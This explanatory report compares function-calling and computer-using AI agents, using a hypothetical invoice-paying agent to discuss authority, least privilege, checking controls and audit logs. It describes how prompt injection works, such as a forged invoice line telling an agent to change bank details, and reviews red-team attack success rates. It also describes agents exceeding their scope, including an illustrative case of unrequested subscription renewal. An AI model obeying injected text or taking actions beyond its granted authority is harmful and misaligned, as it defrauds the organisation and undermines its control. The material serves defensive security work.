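# How much authority to give AI agents: controls and deployment readiness for function-calling and computer-using agents

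## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority to act?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, pursues a goal by acting on other software. An agent with access to a mail system, for example, can send an email itself instead of drafting it for a person to send, as a chatbot would. Companies use agents to fix code, investigate security alerts and process invoices. In each job, the agent's authority is the set of actions it is allowed to take on the company's behalf, as opposed to those it must leave to a person.

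Organisations have long decided what employees and ordinary software may do, but agents are not quite like either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, compares agents with both. Employees exercise judgment and ask for help when a task falls outside their role. Ordinary software works much faster but usually follows a path its developers set in advance. Agents work at the speed of software, but they interpret new information and choose among tools, so they may do things their developers never anticipated. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, distinguishes agents from plain automation by whether people can define success without specifying every step. By this test, a program that pays every invoice on the first of the month is automation. An agent might read an invoice, find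 that the supplier's name does not match the purchase order and work out where to look for an explanation.

### How an agent acts

A language model by itself produces only text. Granados notes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026) that a model without tools can only suggest steps, which the user must then carry out one at a time, such as opening the calendar and sending the email. In an agent, software called the harness does this work instead. It connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which its actions run.

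The model and the harness work in a cycle called the agent loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

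In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in a README, the file that introduces a software project. The model requests a command that prints the file, the harness runs it and returns the file's contents, and the model eventually reports that it has added the diagram. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, with no person involved unless the harness pauses for approval. The user may read only the closing message, but Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the machine.

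An action surface is any route by which an agent can affect other systems. One is the function call, a structured request with named arguments. An agent that acts through function calls is a function-calling agent. Developers define a tool by giving it a name, a description and a list of the values it needs. The model fills in the values and the harness passes them on. For example, a weather tool in Bolin's listing requires a latitude and a longitude.

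Many of these tools come from outside the agent's own software, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by other software. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced MCP in 2024. The weather tool in Bolin's listing is provided through MCP and appears in the same list as the tools built into Codex. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one team may download the same kit many times, but the standard is clearly widespread.

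A computer-using agent acts through the screen instead. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns clicks, keystrokes or scrolling, and the harness performs them and takes another screenshot. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, likens the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. Anthropic's documentation, *Computer use tool*, opens with an example in which a user asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Partway through, the model requests a click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, then a new screenshot to check the result. Like a function call, the click reaches the harness as a structured request, but its effect depends on what is at that point on the screen.

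The command line is a text window where programmers type instructions to an operating system. An agent usually reaches it through a single tool whose main argument is the command to run, so that one tool gives the agent access to many programs and files. Anthropic's example includes a command-line tool alongside the screen controls because Claude typically uses them together. A mixed agent is one that can act through both function calls and a screen, often with a command line as well.

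### Capability, authority and autonomy

An agent's authority is what an organisation has permitted it to do in a given task, as distinct from its capability, which is what it is technically able to do with the access it has. The World Economic Forum treats the gap between the two as the central obstacle to using agents on a large scale, because organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what they should authorise it to do in a particular workflow. A valid password or access key lets an agent into a system without authorising everything it could do there, just as a key to the filing room does not entitle a cleaner to read the files.

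The Forum defines authority as permissions to act, such as reading, writing, communicating or transacting across systems and data. It includes representational authority, which lets an agent act in the organisation's name, for instance by writing to a supplier. It can also include decisional authority, the power to make binding commitments, but only if the organisation has explicitly granted it.

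Autonomy is different from authority. The Forum defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent determines how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without a person directing it in real time. A research agent that chooses where to search but can only read has a lot of autonomy and very little authority. An agent that follows a nearly fixed routine to release a company's payroll has little autonomy but a lot of authority, and it is more dangerous if something goes wrong.

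A case in OpenAI's security guide shows how an agent can have the technical access and spending permission for an action that nobody asked it to take. An agent that processes invoices discovers that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The payment connection works, the company may allow the agent to pay that vendor, and the amount may fall within the agent's limit. But renewing the subscription means entering into a contract, with legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent that task.

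In OpenAI's comparison, an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and take it to someone senior, while conventional software would stop because the renewal matched none of its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its work and attempt the payment. It has the capability, and its autonomy leads it to a sub-goal that its instructions don't mention, but it lacks authority, specifically what the Forum calls decisional authority.

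OpenAI invented this case as an illustration. No attacker is involved, every technical check can pass, and a manager might well have approved the renewal if asked. But the checks cover only the vendor and the amount, which don't show whether the payment belongs to the task. A company that relies on these checks alone leaves the agent to work out the scope of its own job.

### An agent that pays invoices

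A hypothetical company receives 400 supplier invoices a month. A manager approves each invoice, and an agent then pays the approved amount by the due date to the bank account on the supplier's record. The agent may not add suppliers, change bank details or agree to new purchases.

The company could build this agent in two ways. The function-calling version connects to the accounting system's programming interface, which lets other software use the system. It has one tool to list approved invoices, one to look up a supplier and one to submit a payment for a given invoice number. The computer-using version opens the accounting system in a web browser, as a clerk would. It reads the list of approved invoices off the screen, opens one, types the amount and clicks the button that sends the payment.

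Both versions have the same authority, because the company has permitted them to do the same thing, but their capabilities may differ a good deal. If the second version signs in with an ordinary clerk's account, it can open every page the clerk can, perhaps including the one for editing suppliers' bank details.

The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. Here the company would create a separate account for the agent that can only view approved invoices and submit payments. Without such an account, the agent has ambient authority, which is access it inherits from the account or machine it runs on, whether or not the task needs it. Nobody decided to grant this access for the task. An accountant would spot the clerk's access to bank details, but other examples are harder to see. OpenAI advises developers to start an agent's browser with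 an empty set of environment variables, the background settings that a program receives from the machine that launches it. Those settings can include passwords and access keys, and a browser that inherits them may give the agent access to them.

Excess access matters most where it leads to a consequential action, meaning one that has a serious legal, financial, security or external effect or is hard to reverse. Paying a supplier and renewing the subscription in OpenAI's case are both consequential, while looking up an invoice number normally is not. Reading can still cause harm, because an agent may pass on confidential data it has read, and the company cannot make the recipient forget it. An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still cause after all enforced controls have acted. If the accounting system refuses any payment above an approved invoice's amount, the invoice agent's blast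 radius shrinks, however badly the agent behaves.

An attacker can also make an agent go wrong by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. A fraudster might add a line to an otherwise genuine invoice saying that the supplier has changed banks and telling the agent to update the record before paying. This can work because, in the loop described above, the invoice's text enters the same prompt as the company's instructions, and the model has to tell them apart. Anthropic warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands on webpages or in images even when they conflict with the user's instructions, although the company has trained the model to resist such commands and scans screenshots for them.

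Under OpenAI's guide for developers, only direct instructions from the user count as permission, so text on a screen gives an agent no authority to act, however urgent it looks. By that rule, the line in the invoice authorizes nothing, since the fraudster has no authority to pass on. But a rule in the agent's instructions works only as far as the model follows it, and an agent that can edit bank details can still do so after it has been fooled.

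### Why the question is pressing

Organisations are already handing over decisions of this kind. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's sign-off a year earlier. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes the research, which covered 10 markets, to Illumio, a company that sells software for containing security breaches and so stands to gain if readers conclude that agents need tighter limits.

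The 70% figure counts the organisations that have given agents some authority to act, but doesn't measure how much. An organisation could answer yes whether it let an agent close routine support tickets or change its production systems. Respondents were much more cautious about specific powers. Lagonsin reports that 32% were comfortable with AI running security investigations without human review, 29% with AI deploying code changes unsupervised and 26% with AI granting or revoking access permissions.

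Similarly, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from a separate survey that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. The two results are compatible because a company can delegate some decisions while worrying about others.

Still, a sizeable minority has gone beyond experiments. In the Illumio survey, 56% of respondents said they would accept more cyber risk than a year before, and 47% of that group permit autonomous AI actions in production, the live systems a business runs on. That is about a quarter of all respondents, not counting any outside that group who also permit such actions.

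About a quarter of respondents said that an AI system had connected to something without security approval, and similar shares reported that one had accessed data it should not have reached or taken an action that nobody had authorised. The survey also found that 76% had seen at least one security issue or warning sign, but that figure deserves less weight because it includes bad recommendations that nobody had to follow. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm EMA in which 65% of enterprises reported agents going beyond their intended scope. The difference between the two surveys' figures is probably due partly to the wording of the questions, and neither figure measures how much harm was done.

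In the Illumio survey, 69% of respondents thought it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to foresee every possible threat. Yet only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control on the list. Some of the others may define permitted actions but rank two other controls higher. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, gave Zorz another explanation: it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but in Nandakumara's experience they rarely do.

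## How do function calls and computer use differ?

Both versions of the invoice agent do the same job, so we can compare them using a single payment. Suppose a manager has approved invoice 2041, for £1,840, from a supplier called Hartley Paper. (These details are illustrative, like all the numbers in the invoice example.) Suppose also that the harness contains a checking program, which inspects each request from the model and can block it before it is carried out. The accounting system has its own checks, which come after the harness's.

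### One payment as function calls

The function-calling agent needs three calls. It first requests the list of approved invoices. The checking program can confirm that the agent may use this tool, and the accounting system can confirm that the agent's access key is valid and permits reading. The list comes back as text with labelled fields for the invoice number, supplier, amount and due date.

The agent then looks up Hartley Paper and gets back the bank account on the supplier's record, which ends in 7702. The checking program could refuse a lookup for any supplier that has no approved invoice waiting. The last call moves the money:

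`submit_payment(invoice="2041", supplier="Hartley Paper", amount=1840.00, account="...7702")`

That line contains everything the company needs to check. The checking program can compare the amount with the approved invoice and the account with the supplier's record, and block the payment if either differs. If a fraudster's hidden instruction had led the agent to use another account, the program would catch the mismatch before any money left.

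*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes programming interfaces (APIs) as the most legible way for an agent to act. The service that receives a call can authenticate the caller, check that the arguments have the right form, record the request and return a structured result.

A well-formed call can still be a mistake. Zhu and Cai point out that arguments may be valid but wrong in meaning, and that repeating some calls repeats their effect. If the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation of a payment, it may submit the same payment again, and Hartley Paper gets £3,680 unless the accounting system recognises the duplicate. A series of calls that the company permits individually can also have a combined result it would never have allowed.

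### The same payment through the screen

The computer-using agent starts from a screenshot of the accounting system's home page and gets a new one after each step.

| What the agent does | What its request contains | What the checking program could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the list of approved invoices | A click 180 pixels across and 310 down | Any click made while the browser is on a different website |
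| Opens invoice 2041 | A click at 420, 265 | Very little, since a click one row lower opens a different invoice and looks just as legitimate |
| Selects the amount box | A click at 655, 410 | Very little |
| Types the amount | The keystrokes 1840.00 | A figure above a fixed ceiling, if the program can tell that the text is going into the amount box |
| Chooses the account ending in 7702 from a menu | Two clicks | Very little, since the account number appears only in the screenshot |
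| Presses the button marked "Pay" | A click at 1012, 688 | The click itself, if the program can tell which button lies at that point |

None of these requests contains the supplier, the amount and the account together. The browser sends all three together only when it submits the completed form to the accounting system, which can refuse an overpayment as it could with the function call. But the company loses the earlier check in its own harness. That loss matters most when the accounting system is a bought product whose rules the company can't change.

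The checking program can recover some of the meaning from the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that browsers and operating systems keep and that software for blind users relies on. For example, it can find that the button at 1012, 688 is labelled "Pay". But labels are only text that a developer chose, and Zhu and Cai list other things that change what a click does, including the window's layout, which box is active, a notification that pops up at the wrong moment and state that the application doesn't display.

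A more thorough approach is to check the code behind each on-screen control. Clicking a control runs a piece of code called its event handler, which determines what the click does. The system in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to match controls to handlers, then analyses the code to find which functions each handler calls. Developers can write rules for those functions, much as they would for function calls. The method needs the application's code, so it suits the firm that makes the accounting software better than a customer who rents it.

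### Possible actions, identity and records

Before the function-calling agent starts work, the company can tell from its three tools every operation it can perform in the accounting system. Only the values in the calls can vary. A computer-using agent has an equally short list of requests, but the company can learn almost nothing from that list about what the agent can do, because the possible effects include anything that any page within its reach can do.

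*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, an essay on the security of personal agents, describes a user who wants an agent to draft an email but not send it. With function calls, the user leaves out the tool for sending. On a screen, the "Send" button is usually beside the draft, and the user has to trust the agent not to press it. The essay favours withholding an ability over trusting the agent not to use it. When the invoice agent works on a screen, a restricted account can withhold abilities in this way.

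The two kinds of agent also tend to sign in differently. Ping Identity's product documentation page *Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)* says that agents that use APIs can have their own identity and short-lived credentials. It says computer-using agents often log in with a username and password, as a person would, sometimes through an account that several programs share. If the invoice agent uses a clerk's login, the accounting system records that the clerk paid Hartley Paper.

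Ping Identity sells identity management software, and its table describes common practice more than necessity. A company can give a computer-using agent its own login, and a careless company can let five function-calling agents share one access key. The tendency the table describes is still real, because old desktop programs may offer nothing better than a password.

The logs differ for the same reason as the requests. A log of function calls contains the name of each operation, its arguments and its result, so an auditor can search it for every payment above £1,000. A log of computer use contains coordinates, keystrokes and screenshots. To find out what the agent paid, an auditor must look at the screenshots or turn to the accounting system's own log, where the payment may be recorded under the wrong person's name.

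### Access that comes with the machine

A computer-using agent also has access to the machine it works on. The essay on personal agents notes that the agent can see whatever appears on the screen, including private messages and notifications unrelated to the task. The agent's ambient authority also includes files, saved logins and running programs that aren't on the screen.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the system calls and files available on a computer an agent uses. It recorded an agent called Agent S3 carrying out desktop tasks from OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for computer-using agents. The ordinary machine exposed over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system to do something, such as open a file. The agent used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer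 files than were available.

Huang and colleagues also recorded people doing the same tasks, and those people also used only a small part of what was available. Employers have long given clerks computers that can do far more than the job requires, and trusted the clerks not to explore the rest. Trusting an agent in the same way is riskier, because it may misread its task or follow an attacker's instructions.

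The counts are a rough guide to the danger because they weight all files equally, and one file of saved passwords may matter more than the rest of the disk. A company also couldn't simply remove everything the agent left untouched in a test, because the agent might need some of it for next month's invoices.

A function-calling agent also runs on a machine, but its model can reach only what its tools expose. Any unneeded access is more likely to come from the key the tools use. If a developer connected the invoice agent with an administrator's key, the model couldn't use the extra access through the three existing tools, but the key would still have it, and a fourth tool added later could expose it to the model.

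### Command lines and generated code

The command line falls between function calls and computer use. A command is text that a checking program can read, so it is easier to check than a pair of coordinates. A command that submits the Hartley Paper payment might include the supplier, the amount and the account as clearly as the function call did.

But commands can also run programs. The command `python3 pay.py` includes a file's name but doesn't show what the file does. If the agent has just written that file, the checking program has to find it, read it and predict its effects, which no program can do reliably for all code. The file can contain a loop that pays all 400 of the month's invoices, so one approval may cover 400 payments.

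An agent calls a command-line tool like any other function, but the argument can be any command. The harness can check that the argument is text, but it can no longer list the agent's possible actions, because they include everything the agent's account can do with the programs installed on the machine.

Adding such a tool to the invoice agent would also weaken the other three. Suppose the access key for the accounting system is stored in the machine's environment variables. The agent could read the key and contact the accounting system directly, skipping the harness's comparison of amounts and accounts. Any limits built into the accounting system would still apply.

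Gong and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. A command line offers much more than a set of predefined tools, and no one has to build new ones, but a malicious command can run an attacker's code or gain extra privileges. Suppliers of these tools therefore tend to filter commands and run them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

A middle option is to give agents a fixed set of commands for particular applications. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from giving them an unrestricted shell, a program that runs any command they enter. In the paper's experiment, agents could use the shell to find and run the approved commands and to inspect files, but their prompts told them not to change files directly. A prompt may be enough for an experiment, but a company would need a technical control that blocks those changes.

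### Why organisations use screens at all

Companies usually let an agent operate a screen because they have no alternative. Zhu and Cai observe that many important applications have an incomplete API or none that outsiders can use, while a computer-using agent can operate old and proprietary software without anyone building a special connection. A firm with an accounting package from 2005, for example, may have to choose between letting an agent use the software through the screen and having a clerk do the work.

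Computer use is also attractive because it is flexible. The Decoder's *Microsoft finds API agents are faster but GUI agents more flexible* describes a comparison by Microsoft researchers, in which an agent with an API might schedule a meeting in one call, while an agent using the screen opens the calendar, finds the right page and fills in the form. Using the screen is slower, but it works in any calendar with a form. However, Ping Identity warns that minor changes to a page can easily break an agent's routine, whereas APIs usually come in numbered versions that developers can rely on.

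### Does the screen still cost performance?

Until recently, agents also failed more tasks when they used the screen. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents on programming work inside a code editor. The top score was 22.9% when agents could only look, click and type, and 50.7% when they also had a file-editing tool and a command line.

The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap was already narrowing. For successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the gap fell from 35.0 to 27.8 points in seven months.

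By November 2026, the gap had almost disappeared in at least one setting. Aggarwal and Welleck returned to the question in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026). They tested Google's Gemini Flash models on four kinds of task, once through a screen and once through a text API, with the same inputs and underlying operations. The screen and API scores were within four points of each other, and the screen scores were higher on two of the four kinds of task.

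| Task | Score through the API | Score through the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a place in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking part of an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

This is good evidence that operating a screen no longer handicaps a capable model in itself. It is weaker evidence about invoices, because none of the tasks resembles office work and the researchers built the screens for an agent to use, unlike those of the accounting package from 2005.

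Aggarwal and Welleck also cite NeoCognition's ApprenticeBench benchmark, on which they say the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs. They give no scores.

A difference of a point or two between function calling and computer use is weak evidence that either is better. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five other benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases, the scoring program had rejected a valid result, and in the rest, the task was broken.

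Results for ordinary desktop software are more mixed. Zhou and colleagues set agents 440 tasks in 18 applications, including a spreadsheet, a word processor and a web browser. The agents had to reach the same end result either through the screen or through a ready-made library of commands for each application. The best screen agent, running GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent completed 48.2%, despite running the newer GPT-5.5, but it took about three minutes a task, compared with seven and a half for the screen agent.

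The researchers examined 80 of the command-line agent's failures and traced 93.8% to commands that were missing or didn't work as described. After they repaired the command library, the agent's success rate rose to 69.3%. That figure is an upper bound, because they made the repairs knowing what the scoring program would check. The screen agent instead failed because it couldn't find the right control, carried out steps in the wrong order, or stopped too soon.

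This result shows the drawback of limiting an agent to a list of operations set in advance. A short list is easy to check, but the agent can't complete a task that needs an operation missing from it. The November comparison gave both surfaces the same operations, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A company connecting an agent to its accounting system can expect its list of operations to be closer to the original library, at least until its developers have found the gaps.

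The kind of task matters as well. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to suit the command line. Every agent that used a command line beat every agent that used the screen, and the command-line agents took fewer steps, 10.7 on average against 18.6. The two groups also ran on different models, so the size of the lead is weak evidence for the effect of the interface alone.

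The way the lead varied by task is more useful. It was narrowest when the agent had to repeat one operation many times, which it could do with enough taps, and much wider when the agent had to filter or rank many items. By analogy, an agent using a screen may do well enough at paying invoices one after another but badly at finding the ten largest overdue ones.

Even two text interfaces can give very different results. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave agents the same abilities through MCP and through a command line. With one small model, Qwen3-14B, agents scored 20.1 through MCP and 56.7 through the command line on simulated household tasks, but 64.4 through MCP and 59.5 through the command line on simulated shopping. The interface that is easiest to check may not work best with a company's model, so the company will have to test both on its own tasks.

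Epoch AI, a research group, found that agents can complete much of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, with little or no use of the graphical screen. A high score may therefore reflect skill with files and commands, which makes it less informative for a company whose old accounting software can be operated only through its screen.

### When the function call is more dangerous

Function calls are easier to read, but that doesn't limit what they can do. Zhu and Cai note that an API can expose high-impact operations with precise arguments. Suppose the accounting system's API has an operation that updates suppliers' bank details in bulk, and a developer gives it to the agent because it came with the package. One call could then redirect all 400 of the month's payments. The call would be easy to read, but the harness would still pass it on if nobody had written a rule against it.

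The clerk's page for the same job might allow one change at a time and require a colleague to confirm each one. Safeguards like these often exist only on the screen, because the API's designers assumed that the calling software had already made the necessary checks. A computer-using agent confined to that page would be harder to follow than an agent calling the API, but it could do much less damage.

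## How often do the two kinds of agent go wrong?

A company choosing between the two versions of the invoice agent would want to know which one a fraudster could fool more easily. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model before its September release. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a security firm, tried prompt injection on agents that call tools, write code, operate a screen or browse the web. The tool-calling agents are the closest match for the function-calling invoice agent. Coding agents work mostly through files and a command line.

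The ranking of the surfaces depends on the test. Screen use was the weakest against a fixed set of attacks, but coding was much weaker than screen use against an automated attacker that had practised on the test.

### A fixed set of attacks

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents follow hidden instructions. It used the entries to build the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, working with British and American government bodies that test AI and with several AI developers. "Indirect" means the instructions are in something the agent reads, such as an invoice, rather than in the user's message. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action that it can't reverse, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment nobody intended.

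The version that Gray Swan ran on Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the firm selected because they tended to work on more than one model. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 4.1% for screen use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

That result favours the function-calling version of the invoice agent, but it is based on very few successful attacks. Anthropic's counts add up to 7,124 runs, in which five attacks succeeded, most of them against computer-using agents. One or two more or fewer successes would have changed the figure for computer-using agents considerably.

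The rate also depends on which attacks are in the collection. In July 2026, The Decoder reported rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and the September figures for the same two models are 4.8% and 6.5%.

Other developers' models did worse. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Claude models ran this test without their special protections against prompt injection, while Gray Swan reached the other models through their public services, which may include such protections. If anything, this difference helped Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also left out any model that the competitions had targeted, because people tailor attacks to the model they target, and those attacks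 work better on it.

### An attacker that practises

A model can resist every attack on a list and still be vulnerable to a new one. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can create "a false sense of security", so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. Shade then attacked the new model 200 times in each scenario. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, which trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

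Anthropic reports both the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The second number matters more if the attacker can keep trying, because a fraudster who sends 200 doctored invoices needs only one of them to work.

The table gives the results for Fable 5.1, including a browser test described below. The safeguards in the coding and screen tests were checks for hidden instructions in whatever a tool returns. In the browser test, the safeguards also included a program that blocks dangerous actions.

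| Test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Screen use, Shade | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks made for an older model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

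In computer use, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts. In coding, the original version succeeded about once in 11 attempts, and the stronger version succeeded more than half the time. The content checks cut the stronger version's success rate by more than three quarters, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

These are stress tests, so the 56.87% figure doesn't estimate a company's chance of being robbed. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, can't practice on it, and risks discovery with every failed attempt.

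Anthropic reports Shade results for coding and screen use but not for ordinary tool calling, and this gap matters for the invoice agent. The 0.0% for tool use comes only from the fixed collection of attacks. In coding, a similarly low figure on that collection did little to predict how often Shade's attacks would succeed.

### Which model was under attack?

An older model produced much of the coding result. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that flag content related to hacking or biology. When one blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an earlier model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In most of these tests, the earlier model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic counted fallbacks in its prompt-injection results for the first time in the September card, reasoning that its customers experience them too.

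| Test of Fable 5.1, without safeguards | Share that went to an older model | Successes against the older model | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 23% | 1 in 1,653 runs | 4 in 5,471 runs |
| Coding, original Shade | 95% | 9.77% of requests | 0 of 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger Shade | About 64% | About 89% of requests (calculated from the overall rate) | 0 of 2,826 requests |
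| Screen use, Shade | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser | 16% | 21 | 8 |

In both coding tests, every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. In the computer-use tests, the classifiers intervened much less, so Fable 5.1 handled most of the requests itself. The coding and computer-use results are therefore largely for different models. Opus 4.8 may have had a further disadvantage, because Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models and could have included Opus 4.8.

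The classifiers decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so the zeros don't show that it is immune to injection when it writes code. The classifiers may have let through the attacks that looked least like hacking, which could also have been the weakest. We don't know how Fable 5.1 would have responded to the attacks that were blocked.

Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gives a cleaner comparison because it answered every request itself in the original coding test. With the model's reasoning mode on and the content checks off, Shade succeeded in 0.3% of coding attempts and 2.25% of screen attempts. The screen was therefore the weaker surface for this model, as it was with the fixed attacks. But the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 19.47% of coding attempts, so a better attacker can reverse the order even when fallbacks contribute little.

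Gray Swan also used different scenarios for the two kinds of agent. The 40 for coding and the 14 for computer use involved different tasks and harmful actions. The company with the invoices would want an experiment that gave both kinds of agent the same job and attacked them with equal skill, but nobody ran one.

Changes in the testing also make it hard to follow one model over time. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's June card, lists a coding rate of 0.41% of attempts for Fable 5. In September it was 9.70%. Fallbacks probably explain much of the increase, since Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests in the later test. But Opus 4.8 itself had a rate of only 2.09% in June, so the attacker or the test conditions must have changed too.

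The problem persists in Anthropic's newer model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the version released in November, many queries about cybersecurity and biology still go to less capable models. Paying invoices has little to do with either subject, but an attacker's hidden text might look enough like hacking to trigger a classifier, and the company's agent would then be running on the older model during the attack. A buyer should find out which models can answer in an agent's place and ask for their failure rates as well.

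### Attacks on web browsing

The browsing test is the closest of these to the work of the computer-using invoice agent, which uses an accounting system through a web browser. Anthropic built 110 web environments, each containing an attack that the agent was sure to encounter, either in screenshots or in text taken from the page. Red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment.

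Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Fallbacks again made a large difference. Opus 4.8 took over in about 11% of attempts, and 20 of the 29 successes were against it. Roughly one in six attempts that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with fewer than one in 100 of those that stayed with Fable 5.1.

With all the safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. This is encouraging because the safeguards run in products that people can buy. But the attackers hadn't practised on these models or safeguards, and the coding results show that a model can do well against one attacker and badly against a better one. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, but successful attacks on an agent with access to payments might be more serious.

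The same content checks helped little in the Shade test of screen use. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.07% with or without them, and Fable 5's fell only from 2.50% to 1.93%. In coding, the checks cut Fable 5's rate from 9.70% to 2.42%. A company can't assume that a filter will work as well on what an agent sees on a screen as it does on text.

### How quickly the rates have fallen

The screen results were very different in February 2026, when VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded. When the agent used a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

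By September, the same number of attempts against Fable 5.1 produced at least one success in two of 14 screen scenarios. The tests may not be identical, but test design alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall. A company that ruled out computer use because of the February figures has reason to reconsider it.

The attack success rate for coding was 0% in February, but stronger attackers later succeeded in almost every coding scenario, so the early result didn't mean the problem was solved. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, too, has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

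### Who publishes rates by surface?

In February, VentureBeat counted one developer, Anthropic, that published such numbers. OpenAI also measures prompt injection, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a single section on the subject, with no separate headings for screens, code or tools.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, an October news report (Cross, 2026), gives OpenAI's figures for another of its models, GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 2.9% of the indirect attacks worked. Indirect attacks are the ones that matter for an agent reading suppliers' invoices. The 2.9% is not comparable with Anthropic's 4.1% for screens or 0.0% for tools, because the two companies used different attacks, and OpenAI's number is an overall score, while Anthropic's two are for single surfaces after 15 attempts.

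A buyer therefore can't use published figures to choose between, say, an OpenAI agent that calls functions and an Anthropic agent that works on a screen. The Gray Swan benchmark is more useful for comparing developers because it tests all their models against the same attacks.

### Attacks that the rates leave out

Prompt injection is only one way to attack an agent. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested real computer-using agents under attack and identified seven classes of vulnerability. They argue that these agents blur the line between what can be trusted and what can't, in ways that older methods of security analysis miss.

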